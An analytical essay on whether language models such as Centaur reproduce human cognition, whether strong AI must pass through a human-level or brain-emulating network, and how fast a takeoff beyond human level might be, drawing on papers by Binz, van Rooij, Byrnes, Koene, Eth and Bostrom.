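Namazova and colleagues doubt that a model's success at predicting someone's next choice shows much about whether it can produce human behaviour. Their example is a game with two slot machines, in which the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. A player might stay with the first machine for 55 rounds, notice the change and play the second for the remaining 45. The rule "same as last time" would correctly predict 98 of the player's 99 choices after the first round, but a program that played the game by this rule would never switch machines.

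In the slot-machine game, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less well to the change, and some runs never adapted at all. The choices it had to predict came from a standard learning model, not from people, which weakens the comparison a little. Centaur also made substantially more errors than people on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. In that test, players must discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes.

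The two teams disagree about a task in which players have either one or six free choices between slot machines. People explore more when they have more choices left, because they can use what they learn. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's average reward was close to people's (54.12 points against 52.78) and reported a similar level of exploration. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce the effect of having more choices, and that its choices did not improve over the six rounds as people's did. Different patterns of choices can produce similar average rewards, but the two findings about exploration still conflict.

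### Ignored instructions and superhuman memory

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text that Centaur received in the four tasks on which it had fitted people best. In one condition they deleted the instructions, in another everything except the choices, and in a third they replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". A person given that order would presumably press J every time, but Centaur went on predicting what the original participants had done. It still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when only the choices were left.

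Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses. But Centaur did best with the original text, so the context had some effect. Its response to the false instruction could also have another explanation. The text still contained the participant's earlier choices, many of which were not J, and a system trained to predict the participant's next choice should give little weight to an instruction the participant is evidently ignoring. On that account, Centaur did what its training rewarded and forecast behaviour from a record, which is still a different process from reading an instruction and acting on it. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks do not refute the broader programme, but he thought the results were enough to "shift the burden of proof".

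Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a repost of a news article from *Science*. Centaur could also be induced to give reaction times of one millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and his colleagues attribute this to Centaur's lack of even the most basic constraints on human cognition. Recalling 256 digits would be a strength in a test of performance, but it is a failure in a test of whether the model works the way people do, because the limit of about seven is a clue to how human memory works.

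Their other objection is that a successful prediction is not an explanation, which would apply even if Centaur never did anything odd. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that the same approach would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not people produced it, and calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises Centaur's supporters for taking functionalism for granted, roughly the view that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. The paper argues that if outputs are the only test, a system with no cognition could pass.

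In Zimmer (2025), a *New York Times* article that appeared before Liu and Ding's tests, Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but he hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories. Live Science later asked the Centaur team about Liu and Ding's findings and had received no response when it published.

The original paper also partly addresses the complaint about explanation. In one experiment, participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people count the favourable ratings and turn to the best expert only to break a tie. This strategy fitted the choices better than the three that psychologists had originally considered, but not as well as Centaur did. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted.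 In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer favourable ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. A weighted average of the two rules, counting ratings and following the best expert, fitted about as well as Centaur (71.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better), and its workings are easy to understand. Centaur thus helped the researchers find a plausible account of how people choose, although Centaur itself may not choose that way.

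### Comparing networks with brain recordings

A network's internal activity might help show whether it thinks like people. Binz and colleagues used scans of 94 people playing the two-step task, made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. They ran Centaur on the same sessions and extracted the numbers passing between its layers before each choice and after each result. For each participant and brain region, they used linear regression to predict the recorded activity from a weighted sum of these numbers. They fitted the weights on two blocks of scans, tested them on a third, and scored them by the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

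Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's, even though Centaur had not been trained on brain data. In a second dataset, from five people who read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner, the advantage was tiny (0.007, 95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013) and was not statistically significant in any single layer. This second analysis was mainly meant to check that retraining had not weakened the existing match between Llama's activity and brain scans.

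A good prediction of this kind requires only that the network contain some of the same information as the brain, not that it share the brain's mechanism. Suppose we scanned people as they multiplied numbers, and recorded the contents of a pocket calculator given the same problems. If a brain region responded more strongly to larger numbers, a weighted sum of the calculator's contents would predict some of that region's activity, because the calculator stores those numbers too, even though it multiplies differently from people. Similarly, any system that plays the two-step task well has to register whether the last flight found treasure, and retraining may only have made such facts easier to read out of Centaur.

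The recordings are also so coarse that quite different circuits could look the same in them. An fMRI measurement pools the activity of a great many neurons over several seconds, and Binz and colleagues then averaged the measurements within each of 100 regions covering the whole cortex.

Researchers who study vision have had a similar argument. Bowers and his colleagues accept neural networks as a way to test hypotheses about vision, but think that stressing successes on brain and behaviour benchmarks, and playing down failures, is unlikely to advance understanding. Defenders of the benchmarks answer that the critics have produced no better model, and that researchers can add new comparisons between models and people to public benchmarks. Both sides could be right, since the best available predictor of brain activity may still work differently from a brain. Interfering with the network would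 be a more telling test. If disabling the part that predicts activity in a certain brain region caused the same errors as damage to that region, it would be much less plausible that the match between them was a coincidence.

### Training on brain data

Donoso would use brain recordings in training. He assumes that what people write or say reflects only part of much richer brain activity. Recordings capture this activity imperfectly, but they may include parts of it that never appear in behaviour, such as signals involved in choosing one word over another. He would keep the usual training data and reserve the scarce recordings for a few valuable steps. He proposes two methods: "reinforcement learning from human brain", which adapts the stage at which people rate a model's answers, and "chain of thought from human brain", which adapts the use of human examples to guide step-by-step reasoning.

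The evidence for this proposal is indirect. Donoso cites experiments in which brain data improved models for image recognition and robotic movement, and others that partly reconstructed imagined or attempted speech from neural signals. These experiments suggest that recordings contain usable information, at least for narrow tasks. But his paper is theoretical, and he acknowledges that the approach is largely unexplored for high-level cognition. A network could also learn to reproduce brain recordings through mechanisms unlike the brain's, just as it can with text. More detailed recordings would rule out more such mechanisms, though perhaps not all.

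### The intractability argument

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that learning human-like cognition from data is computationally intractable, so learning from examples of human behaviour cannot, in practice, produce a program that behaves like a person. They do not deny that cognition may be a form of computation, so such a program may well exist.

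The theorem gives an imaginary engineer ideal conditions, with as many examples of human behaviour as she likes and a free choice of learning method. A situation s is a string of n bits, which could encode what a person has seen and heard so far. In each situation, some set B_s of all the possible behaviours B counts as human-like. The engineer must find a program A, no longer than a given limit, such that

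Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but not too fast. The program therefore only has to do slightly better than guessing.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years. A problem with no such method is called intractable, but it may still be solvable. Small cases may be easy, and so may many large ones, because the definition concerns the worst cases.

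The proof starts from a problem that complexity theorists know to be hard. Given a supply of labelled examples, one must decide whether a short program produces all the labels or whether no short program can do better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues treat the examples as situations and the labels as behaviours. An efficient method for learning human-like behaviour would then solve the hard problem, because one could run it and see whether the program it found beat chance on new examples. No such method exists if a conjecture closely related to P ≠ NP is true, as most computer scientists believe. Since real engineers have worse data and less freedom than the proof assumes, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that real projects will fail too.

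Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects to what the proof assumes about the data. The hard problem allows any distribution of examples, including ones that nothing could learn efficiently. Human behaviour has one particular distribution, and the proof doesn't show that it is among the hard ones. The difference matters in practice. Finding true-or-false settings that satisfy a long list of constraints is a classic intractable problem, yet engineers routinely solve very large instances of it when they check chip designs, because those instances have structure that the worst cases lack. The proof also doesn't depend on the examples being about people. If the situations are images and the behaviours are the names of digits, the same reasoning would seem to rule out learning to read handwritten numbers, which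 neural networks have done for decades.

To repair the proof, Guerzhoy argues, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in biases that make some patterns easier than others for particular learning systems to learn. Limiting the theorem to a difficult subset of human behaviour would require defining that subset. Defenders could correctly answer that nobody knows the distribution of human behaviour well enough to call it easy, but this would leave open a question that van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have settled. Their theorem also concerns only behaviour, so even a repaired version would not show that matching human thought processes is harder than matching human performance.

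### Why a process match is harder

Training a network to think like people is harder than training it to perform like them, which requires only answers that someone can check. Developers would need either a good theory of the human process or data that distinguish it from the alternatives. Psychology has no unified theory of cognition. Choices, response times and brain scans each exclude some alternatives, but the Centaur model fitted all three fairly well and still behaved in ways no person would.

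The two goals can also conflict. GPT-6 Astra's quick mastery of unfamiliar games and a memory for 256 digits are both useful, but people don't work that way. A developer who wanted a network to match the human process would have to remove such advantages. That may be worthwhile for a psychologist, but few customers would pay for a network with a worse memory.

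## Whether strong AI must pass through a human-level network

Developers have little reason to make a network think like a person, so strong AI will probably arrive without such a network unless every other approach fails. The argument that some kind of human-level network must come first has three premises. The first is that the human mind, the only known general intelligence, runs on a neural network. The second is that other designs have had decades to produce another general intelligence and have not done so. The third is that ability grows gradually, so a machine that far exceeds people must once have equalled them.

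### What a single example proves

Kurzweil argues, according to the Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, that brain science and computing are both advancing so fast that by some foreseeable date people will know how the brain works and have machines powerful enough to emulate it. The article calls this "in some sense an existence proof" for AI. The brain is good evidence that strong AI is possible, because it is ordinary matter arranged in a way that can think. A machine that reproduced the arrangement closely enough should have the same abilities. But this doesn't show that every other arrangement would fail.

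Flight is the usual counterexample. For most of history, the only things heavier than air that could fly wherever they chose were animals with flapping wings. Many inventors therefore built machines that flapped, with little success. A flapping wing provides both lift and thrust, whereas an aeroplane uses a fixed wing for lift and a propeller or jet for thrust. Birds were still useful to study. The Wright brothers watched how soaring birds twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and built wings that twisted in a similar way, but they didn't copy most of a bird's anatomy.

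The comparison with flight has limits. The Wrights could measure lift in a wind tunnel, but nobody has an agreed theory of intelligence to test designs against, so it makes more sense to stay close to the one design that works. Intelligence may also have fewer practical solutions than flight. Other clever animals, such as crows and octopuses, can't settle this because they probably inherited their neurons from the same distant ancestor as humans, so they are not independent examples.

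The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" and founded the Carboncopies foundation to promote it, makes a more careful argument for starting from the brain. In *Toward Tractable AGI* (2012), he accepts that an elegant mathematical approach to general intelligence may be sound in theory, but objects that such methods can be hopelessly slow, while the brain contains many shortcuts suited to the world people live in.

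A theoretical design called AIXI illustrates his point. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations, gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, and picks the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore counts about a thousand times as much. The design contains no neural network, and it would adapt to an enormous range of environments, but no computer can run it. Even a version restricted to programs of exactly 100 bits would have to try more than 10³⁰ programs.

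So a practical general intelligence needs short-cuts, and the brain is one good place to look for them. Training a neural network also produces short-cuts, by adjusting its weights to fit the data. Some of these may resemble the brain's, but the Centaur model's superhuman memory for digits suggests that others may not.

### The symbolic alternative

For several decades, many researchers expected strong AI to come from programs that manipulate symbols. The best-known statement of this approach is Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), which proposed that a "physical symbol system" has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Such a system stores expressions made of symbols, such as "Socrates is a man", and can create, copy and change them. It solves problems by searching through possible steps, using rules of thumb to shorten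 the search.

Newell and Simon also made a claim of necessity, but about symbol systems rather than neural networks. They expected analysis to show that anything with general intelligence, including a person, is a symbol system, and they offered this as a hypothesis that evidence could overturn. The hypothesis doesn't strictly rule out neural networks, because a network might manipulate symbols at some level of description.

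In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued against the supporters of neural networks, then known as connectionists. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A symbol system explains this because it builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rule. A network could easily have one thought without the other, so if it had both, its design would not explain why. They concluded that a network either fails to explain this feature of thought or merely implements a symbol system.

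Connectionists replied that a network can represent structure without storing separate symbols. In Paul Smolensky's scheme, each word and each role in the sentence is a list of numbers, and multiplying the two lists binds the word to its role. Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the lover's role is (1, 0) and the loved one's role is (0, 1). Multiplying every number in a word by every number in its role, and adding the results for the two people, gives a small table. Its columns are (1, 2) and (3, 1) when John loves Mary, and they swap when Mary loves John. The network uses the same parts for both thoughts but keeps the thoughts distinct, and multiplying the table by either role recovers the person in that role. Fodor answered that this showed only that a network could have the right structure, and did not explain why every human mind has it.

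In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to follow simple commands. Networks that had learned "jump" and "walk twice" usually could not carry out "jump twice". In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a standard type of network on a long series of small invented languages, and it then combined new words about as systematically as people did. The network had no built-in rules for combining symbols, so training can supply at least some of the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network would lack.

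No purely symbolic program has come near the breadth of a large language model, which is a good reason to expect strong AI to use neural networks. Symbolic programs have succeeded at narrower tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 through search and a hand-written method of scoring positions, but it could only play chess.

The failure of other designs to produce a general intelligence is a weak reason to think that strong AI must use neural networks. Someone in 1990 could have made the same argument against neural networks, which had also had decades to produce one and had failed. They lacked data and computing power, and their critics could not distinguish this from a flaw in the design. Since then, most of the money and talent has gone into networks, so the failure of other designs is little evidence of what they could do with similar resources.

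A program without a network could also produce a network's behaviour. In one simple kind of network, each unit passes on its total if the total is positive and otherwise outputs zero. For any particular input, some units are on and the rest are off, and the whole network reduces to one linear formula. A programmer could in principle replace the network with a list of rules that gives the same answers, where each rule states a condition on the input and the formula to apply. But with only 100 units, the list might need as many as 2¹⁰⁰ rules, and the obvious way to find them would be to train the network first. Human-level behaviour therefore does not strictly require a human-level network, though it could still require one in practice.

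### Critics who think current networks will fall short

Some critics think that networks of the present kind will never reach AGI. Gary Marcus has long favoured hybrids that combine networks with symbolic reasoning. If he is right that networks can't reach AGI alone, that casts doubt on the performance version. Strong AI would have to come from something more than a network, and a network that matches people in every area might never exist.

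Whether the performance version holds depends heavily on what counts as a network. If a language model reaches human level only with the help of the ordinary software around it, the system would be a counterexample under a strict definition. A defender could count the whole system as a network, but that would make the claim easy to satisfy and much less interesting.

Other critics think that what AI lacks can be found in the brain. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to neuroscience, has argued that nobody will create fully intelligent machines without understanding how the brain works. Like Kurzweil's, his claim is about what researchers need to know. They could meet this requirement by learning the brain's principles and using them in a quite different machine, as the Wrights did with birds.

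*A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) builds on an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected the effective computing power behind AI to grow by about ten orders of magnitude in a decade. Aschenbrenner expected growth to slow sharply after that, because nobody could keep multiplying the budget once a single computing cluster cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Koene argues that if AGI has not arrived by then, further scaling is unlikely to be cost-effective, and progress will depend on new insights that may have to come from the brain. He is most interested in how different parts of the brain combine their methods, which researchers could miss by studying one region at a time.

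This is a sensible reason to fund brain research as insurance. It supports practical necessity only if scaling stalls and researchers find no other source of ideas. There is little sign of a stall so far. As described earlier, the time horizons METR measures are growing rapidly, and GPT-6 Astra quickly mastered unfamiliar games.

A more radical objection applies to computers in general. Kirkpatrick (2025) argues that the standard theory of computation leaves out some things that matter to intelligence. For example, mathematicians prove theorems that lie outside a computer's logic, and neurons have more complex functions than transistors. If this were right, strong AI might require something closer to biology than an ordinary trained network.

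The argument from mathematics doesn't show that people can prove things a machine can't. Goodstein's theorem, which is about whole numbers, can't be proved from the usual axioms of arithmetic. Mathematicians prove it with the stronger axioms of set theory, but a computer can use those too. Any fixed, consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, but this doesn't show that people can prove them when a machine can't. Neurons are more complex than transistors, but that alone is no obstacle, because a computer can use thousands of transistors to do the work of one neuron. Neurons would be an obstacle if they did something that matters for thought and that no computation could approximate well enough, but nobody has demonstrated that they do.

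### Passing human level without stopping there

The premise that ability grows by degrees is open to doubt, although it looks like the safest of the three, because AI ability may not behave like a single number that changes over time without jumps. If ability does behave like such a number, a(t), and it starts below the human level h and ends above it, then a(t) = h at some moment, by the intermediate value theorem.

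Developers release new models months apart, and a new model may be far better than the last, so released models could skip human level. Training is more gradual, because each correction changes the weights only slightly. Even if a released model went well beyond human level, an unfinished version of it may have been at human level briefly during training. In that case a human-level network existed, but nobody tested it, so nobody had any warning of what came next. Training could also skip human level, because a small change in the weights can sometimes produce a large change in what a model gets right.

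A bigger difficulty is that each ability has its own human level, and a machine can pass these levels at different times. A system might overtake people at mathematics in its first year, at programming in its third and at long-term memory in its ninth. It would not match or exceed people at everything until the ninth year, and by then it would have been better at mathematics for eight years, so it would never have resembled an ordinary person.

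Part of the original premise still holds, because a machine whose abilities grow without jumps must match or exceed people at everything before it can strictly exceed them at everything. If all its abilities end up above human level, the lowest of them must reach human level at some point, and at that moment the others are at that level or higher. But superintelligence requires only that a machine far exceed the best people in *nearly* every field, so one stubborn weakness could keep its lowest ability below human level indefinitely.

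Aircraft surpassed birds without matching all their abilities. They fly faster and higher than any bird and carry far more, but no airliner can land on a branch or get its energy from berries. Engineers built supersonic jets without solving those problems. Astra's skill at unfamiliar games and other models' failure to design useful evaluations suggest that today's AI systems are similarly uneven.

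### Better at research than at everything else

The unevenness matters most if a machine's strongest ability is AI research. A system that was better than people at designing AI, but worse at many other things, might design a successor that far exceeded people at nearly everything. Superintelligence could then arrive without any network first matching people in all areas. The research system might not be a network, and its successor might have a new design.

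Whether this is possible depends on how many human abilities research requires. It doesn't require all of them. Leonhard Euler produced a great deal of mathematics after going blind, and there have been distinguished deaf scientists. Some other abilities are much harder to do without. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison kept his above-average intelligence but could no longer form lasting memories of new events. He could hold a conversation but could not have run a research project, since he would have forgotten each day's results. A machine with the same impairment could partly compensate by rereading its notes.

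Judgement about which problems to attempt and when to give up on an idea is harder to automate. If good research judgement draws on most of what people know and can do, a machine might have to match people at nearly everything before it could replace human researchers, which would leave little of the human-level step to skip. If research consists mostly of programming, mathematics and experiments that a computer can score, a narrow system could do much of it.

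People could also supply whatever the machine lacks. A team that chose the research directions and left the rest to AI could in principle build a superintelligence before any single machine had matched a person, though the people would slow the work down. This seems the most plausible way to avoid the human-level stage, since no machine would need good research judgement. It would still rely on neural networks, because the AI systems that now help with research are built around them.

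### Three routes to strong AI

A network trained on text and games could reach human-level performance without anyone scanning a brain, so brain emulation has to come first only if the human-level network must be a copy of a brain. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) distinguishes emulation from two other routes to strong AI and examines what each would need.

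| Route | How it would work | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| AI built from scratch | Programmers devise algorithms that produce intelligence | Computer hardware and AI research |
| Brain-inspired AI | Researchers study the brain and borrow key features of its design | Hardware and a conceptual understanding of the brain |
| Emulation | Researchers scan one person's brain, turn the scan into a model and run it | More hardware, a more detailed knowledge of the brain, and probably nanoscale probes to record inside it |

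The boundaries between these routes are not sharp. Eth counts work that extends existing machine learning as part of the from-scratch route, although artificial networks took their basic idea from neurons. He places emulation of a generic human brain, which is all the copying version requires, somewhere between brain-inspired AI and emulation of a particular person.

He thinks hardware and AI research together are both necessary and sufficient for building AI from scratch. They reinforce each other, since faster computers let researchers test more algorithms and better algorithms help engineers design chips. If he is right, researchers can reach strong AI without understanding or copying a brain.

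Eth's main concern is safety. He would like emulation to come first, because a copied person would bring human values such as compassion and could help make later kinds of AI safe. He considers brain-inspired AI the worst of the three, since it would be as messy as a brain without reliably having a person's values. His advice to speed up emulation makes sense only if strong AI could be reached without it.

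He also sees a danger in his own advice, because the neuroscience needed for emulation would help people build brain-inspired AI too, and they might finish that first. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, thinks brain-inspired AI would come first.

### Would emulation researchers build something else first?

*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes, 2023) describes two ways to write an emulation. The first would be an immense list of neurons with their measured properties and connections, which programmers could write without knowing what any neuron was for. The second would look like an unusually complicated machine-learning program. Its programmers would understand the learning algorithms and load one person's memories and habits from a scan.

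Byrnes thinks the list will not work without the understanding. Needing that understanding is a problem for the copying version, because anyone who understood the brain's learning algorithms well enough to write the second program could also run them without loading a particular person, and the result would be brain-inspired AI. If emulations did somehow come first, he expects their lead would last a couple of years at most.

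His examples concern cells that do unexpected things. When young animals suckle, certain neurons in the mother's brain release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised bursts every few minutes. This pattern is easy to describe, and the designer of a brain-inspired machine could simply program a pulse. But researchers took decades to explain it from the properties of the cells, which communicate partly through chemicals released from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. A neuron-by-neuron copy would have to reproduce this chemistry correctly.

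Byrnes's earlier post *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* argues that the brain may do a given job in a simple and elegant way or in some bizarre way that nobody would discover without looking in odd places. Someone building AI can ignore the bizarre parts or replace them with something simpler, but someone copying a brain can't safely do so without knowing which parts matter.

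The economist Robin Hanson takes the opposite view in *The Age of Em*, which Byrnes quotes at length. Hanson argues that the brain exists to process signals, so evolution should have kept its signals largely separate from the many other physical processes in its cells. Artificial ears already work because engineers could identify the relevant signals and ignore the rest. If scientists learn how each type of cell transforms its signals, they can copy the whole brain by copying the cells.

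In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation*, Koene proposed emulating a brain by drawing boxes around small pieces of it and working out how each turns its inputs into outputs. An engineer who studied an unknown electronic component this way would record its ones and zeros and ignore the heat it gave off. Koene also pointed out that people can run Macintosh software on a PC without copying the Macintosh atom by atom. He cited Theodore Berger's work on a chip to replace part of the hippocampus, a region crucial for forming memories, as a proof of principle.

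Koene gives the mathematics that Berger's group used, called a Volterra series. In a simplified form, it predicts the output of a box from its recent inputs:

output = Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …

Here xᵢ is the input i time steps ago. The numbers hᵢ give the effect of each past input alone, and the numbers hᵢⱼ give the combined effect of each pair. Researchers find these numbers by recording many inputs and outputs and choosing the values that best predict the outputs. The formula can describe a piece of brain tissue quite accurately without explaining what the tissue is for.

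The method becomes harder as a neuron's memory gets longer. If only the past second matters and the recording has a step for every millisecond, the method needs 1,000 numbers for single inputs and a million for pairs. In one of Byrnes's examples, neurons link a new taste to nausea several hours later through chemical changes that can take up to eight hours to fade. Covering eight hours would take 28.8 million numbers for single inputs and more than 800 trillion for pairs. A modeller could avoid this by adding one variable for the level of the chemical, but would have to know that the chemical matters, which is the sort of understanding the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

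A study of a computer chip illustrates both sides of this dispute. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used standard neuroscience methods to analyse a software copy of a simple 1970s microprocessor, reconstructed from microscope images, while it ran three video games. When they disabled transistors one at a time, some seemed essential to only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but these transistors do general jobs that one program happens to need. The neuroscientist Michael Lewicki told Communications of the ACM that brains and microprocessors aren't really comparable, because a whole field has spent decades developing tools for the brain. But he agreed that it is hard to work out what a circuit does by inspecting its components, and that more data would not be enough without theory.

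The methods failed to explain the chip, but the software copy still ran the games correctly. So people can copy a system before they understand how it works, as Hanson and the younger Koene hoped. The copy worked because engineers already knew exactly how a transistor behaves. Neuroscientists don't have equivalent rules for every kind of neuron, and Byrnes's examples suggest there may be a great many to find.

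Koene has since moved closer to Byrnes. In a podcast interview, he called it a bit naive to think that scanning a brain and assembling its mechanisms would be enough. To check whether a model hippocampus works, for instance, researchers need to know a good deal about how a real one works. He still thinks they can copy a particular person without understanding everything about that person. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) also use functional tests to decide how faithful a model has to be.

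The remaining disagreement is about how useful this knowledge would be to AI developers. A neuroscientist could know what a healthy hippocampus does under hundreds of test conditions and still not know the algorithm behind it. That might be enough to check an emulation but not to build brain-inspired AI. Byrnes's conclusion is therefore likely rather than certain, and a great advance in recording from living brains could overturn it. But Koene's own argument for emulation research in 2024 was that it would produce insights for AGI. If it does, AI developers could use each insight as soon as it appeared, while the emulation would still need all the other parts of the brain.

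Partial copies of the brain could also help AI developers early. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* suggests that a model of the brain's electrical structure that cannot learn might be fairly easy to make and already useful. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes emulations as tools for finding nature's computational solutions and using them elsewhere.

In reply to Byrnes, a reader who had attended a workshop on emulation suggested avoiding most of the neuroscience by recording a mouse's surroundings and behaviour in great detail and training an artificial network to control a virtual mouse in the same way. If this worked for people, it might produce strong AI from human data without anyone understanding the brain. But the result would be a simulation, not an emulation, so it would not help the copying version.

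### The likely order

AI built from scratch has a large lead over emulation. Trained networks already outperform most people on many tests, but as far as Byrnes knows, nobody has built a model that reproduces all the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that human brain emulation is decades away without help from AGI. Even the 2040s estimates it cites generally refer to simulating a brain for a few seconds.

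The post argues that emulation would still take years if AGI arrived tomorrow, because some of the work is physical. After months of tests on mice, technicians would have to preserve, slice and scan a brain. Each emulation would then need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. These are rough estimates for a technology that does not exist, and cheaper methods may appear. Even so, the estimates make it hard to see why emulation would overtake a rival technology that already works and attracts far more money.

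Brain-inspired AI is harder to date, because it may never arrive as a separate event. If neuroscientists discover a better way to store memories, developers can add it to a trained network, and historians may disagree about whether the result was built from scratch or based on the brain. A complete design taken from the brain seems likely to arrive later than strong AI built from scratch, unless present methods stall.

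The claim that strong AI requires copying the brain therefore fails, both as a strict requirement and as a practical one. Strong AI will probably come before emulation, and may well be what makes it possible. The claim would regain some plausibility only if every other route stalled and copying needed much less understanding than Byrnes expects.

The process version is no better supported as a requirement. A machine can reach the same answer as a person by a different process, and some already do. Byrnes's argument supports this version a little, since AI that used the brain's learning algorithms might think somewhat as people do. But the argument shows only that such AI would probably come before emulation, and AI built from scratch could come before both.

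The performance version of the claim is the most defensible. If strong AI is defined by ability, this version reduces to the claim that only a neural network can reach human level. A neural network is not strictly necessary, but the claim is plausible in practice, at least for the near future and if the network may use ordinary software as a tool. No other design is close. A symbolic or hybrid system that reached human level first would refute the claim, and nobody has shown that such a system is impossible.

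If strong AI means superintelligence, the claim is that some network must first match people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. A system built around a trained network will very likely come before superintelligence, but it may be far better than people at some tasks and still worse at others. A network that matches people across the whole range could come late, or people working with these uneven systems could build superintelligence without one.

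## How hard the step beyond human level is

If a neural network matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks before anyone builds a superintelligence, how much warning that gives depends on how much work remains. Researchers have spent about seventy years trying to reach human level. If the next step took just as long, people would have decades to study human-level machines and decide what to do about them. A step that took a few months might be over before experts agreed that a machine had reached human level.

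In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the move from human-level machines to superintelligence a takeoff. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the researcher Katja Grace's summary of the chapter for a reading group, he thought a moderate or fast takeoff was likely but could not rule out a slow one.

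### Effort and resistance

Bostrom's argument starts from a simple relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort / resistance

Nick Bostrom calls the effort that people and machines put into making a system smarter "optimization power". He calls the system's resistance to that effort "recalcitrance", which is higher when the same amount of effort improves the system less.

The time the step takes depends heavily on effort and resistance, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose human level is 1 and superintelligence begins at 10. If people supply one unit of effort and resistance is 10, intelligence rises by 0.1 a year and the step takes 90 years. If the machine also contributes effort equal to its own intelligence, I, total effort is 1 + I, which rises from 2 at human level to 11 at the end. The step then takes 10 × ln(11/2), or about 17 years.

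But later improvements may be harder than early ones. If resistance rises with the square of intelligence, as 10I², it grows from 10 at human level to 1,000 at the end of the step, while effort reaches only 11. The step then takes about 422 years, much longer than people working alone would need against constant resistance.

| Assumption | Yearly gain at level 1 | Yearly gain at level 10 | Years for the step |
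|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, constant resistance | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90 |
| Machine adds effort, constant resistance | 0.2 | 1.1 | 17 |
| Machine adds effort, resistance rises with the square | 0.2 | 0.011 | 422 |

Grace calls the relation true by definition, so it can't be evidence for any of these rows. Intelligence also has no agreed unit, so "ten times human level" has no agreed meaning. The argument therefore depends on reasons to expect that effort will grow and resistance will stay low.

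Bostrom expects the effort put into improving a human-level machine to grow, because the machine would attract money and attention and would do more and more of the work itself. Beyond a point he calls "crossover", the system's own work drives most of its improvement. He also gives reasons why improvement might be easy. A machine that had just learned to read well could absorb the whole internet, its owners could buy far more hardware, or one last insight could make a nearly finished design work.

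A commenter on Grace's summary asked why a machine would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. Later events support this objection, since developers trained language models on a large part of the internet, and bought enormous amounts of hardware for them, while the models were still far below human level in many respects. Because these easy gains came before human level, they will do less to speed up the step beyond it.

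Grace also checked whether more money reliably speeds up a technology. She chose renewable energy before looking at the results. Government funding jumped in the early 1980s, but by several measures progress hardly changed pace. This is evidence from only one technology, but it is a reason to doubt that a rush of investment alone would speed up progress.

She considers the approach to crossover the most controversial part of the argument, and uses Google to show how far away crossover could be. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, its own staff might spend only 0.5% of their working hours searching, so the improvement would save them 0.05% of their time. The next improvement would then arrive about 1.0005 times as fast. A strong feedback loop requires a product that does most of the company's own work.

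### How long machines took to cross the human range

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein looks large only because people compare themselves with one another. On a scale that also includes mice, the two would be very close together. If so, AI would spend a long time below human level and then go from the level of the dullest person to that of the cleverest almost at once.

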